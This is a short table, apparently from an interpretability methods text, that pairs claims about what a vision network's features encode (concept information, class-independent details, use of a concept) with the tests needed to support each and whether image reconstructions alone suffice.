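| They carry at least a certain number of bits about a concept | How accurately people or a program can read the concept from held-out reconstructions | Yes, as a minimum |
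| They carry details of this head, beyond the kind of animal | Identification among heads of the same class, or an improvement over a decoder that knows only the class | Yes |
| They have lost the concept | Images that differ in the concept but have the same features | No; a poor reconstruction is only a hint |
| The concept is easy to read | A simple probe, tested on new images and compared with a baseline | No |
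| Training made the network encode the concept | The same test on an untrained copy and on the pixels | Partly, if training preserved the concept better than its surroundings |
| Particular features encode the concept | Decoding those features alone, decoding the rest, and editing them | Partly, with these additional tests |
| The network uses the concept | A change in its output after removing or editing the concept, larger than for random changes | No |
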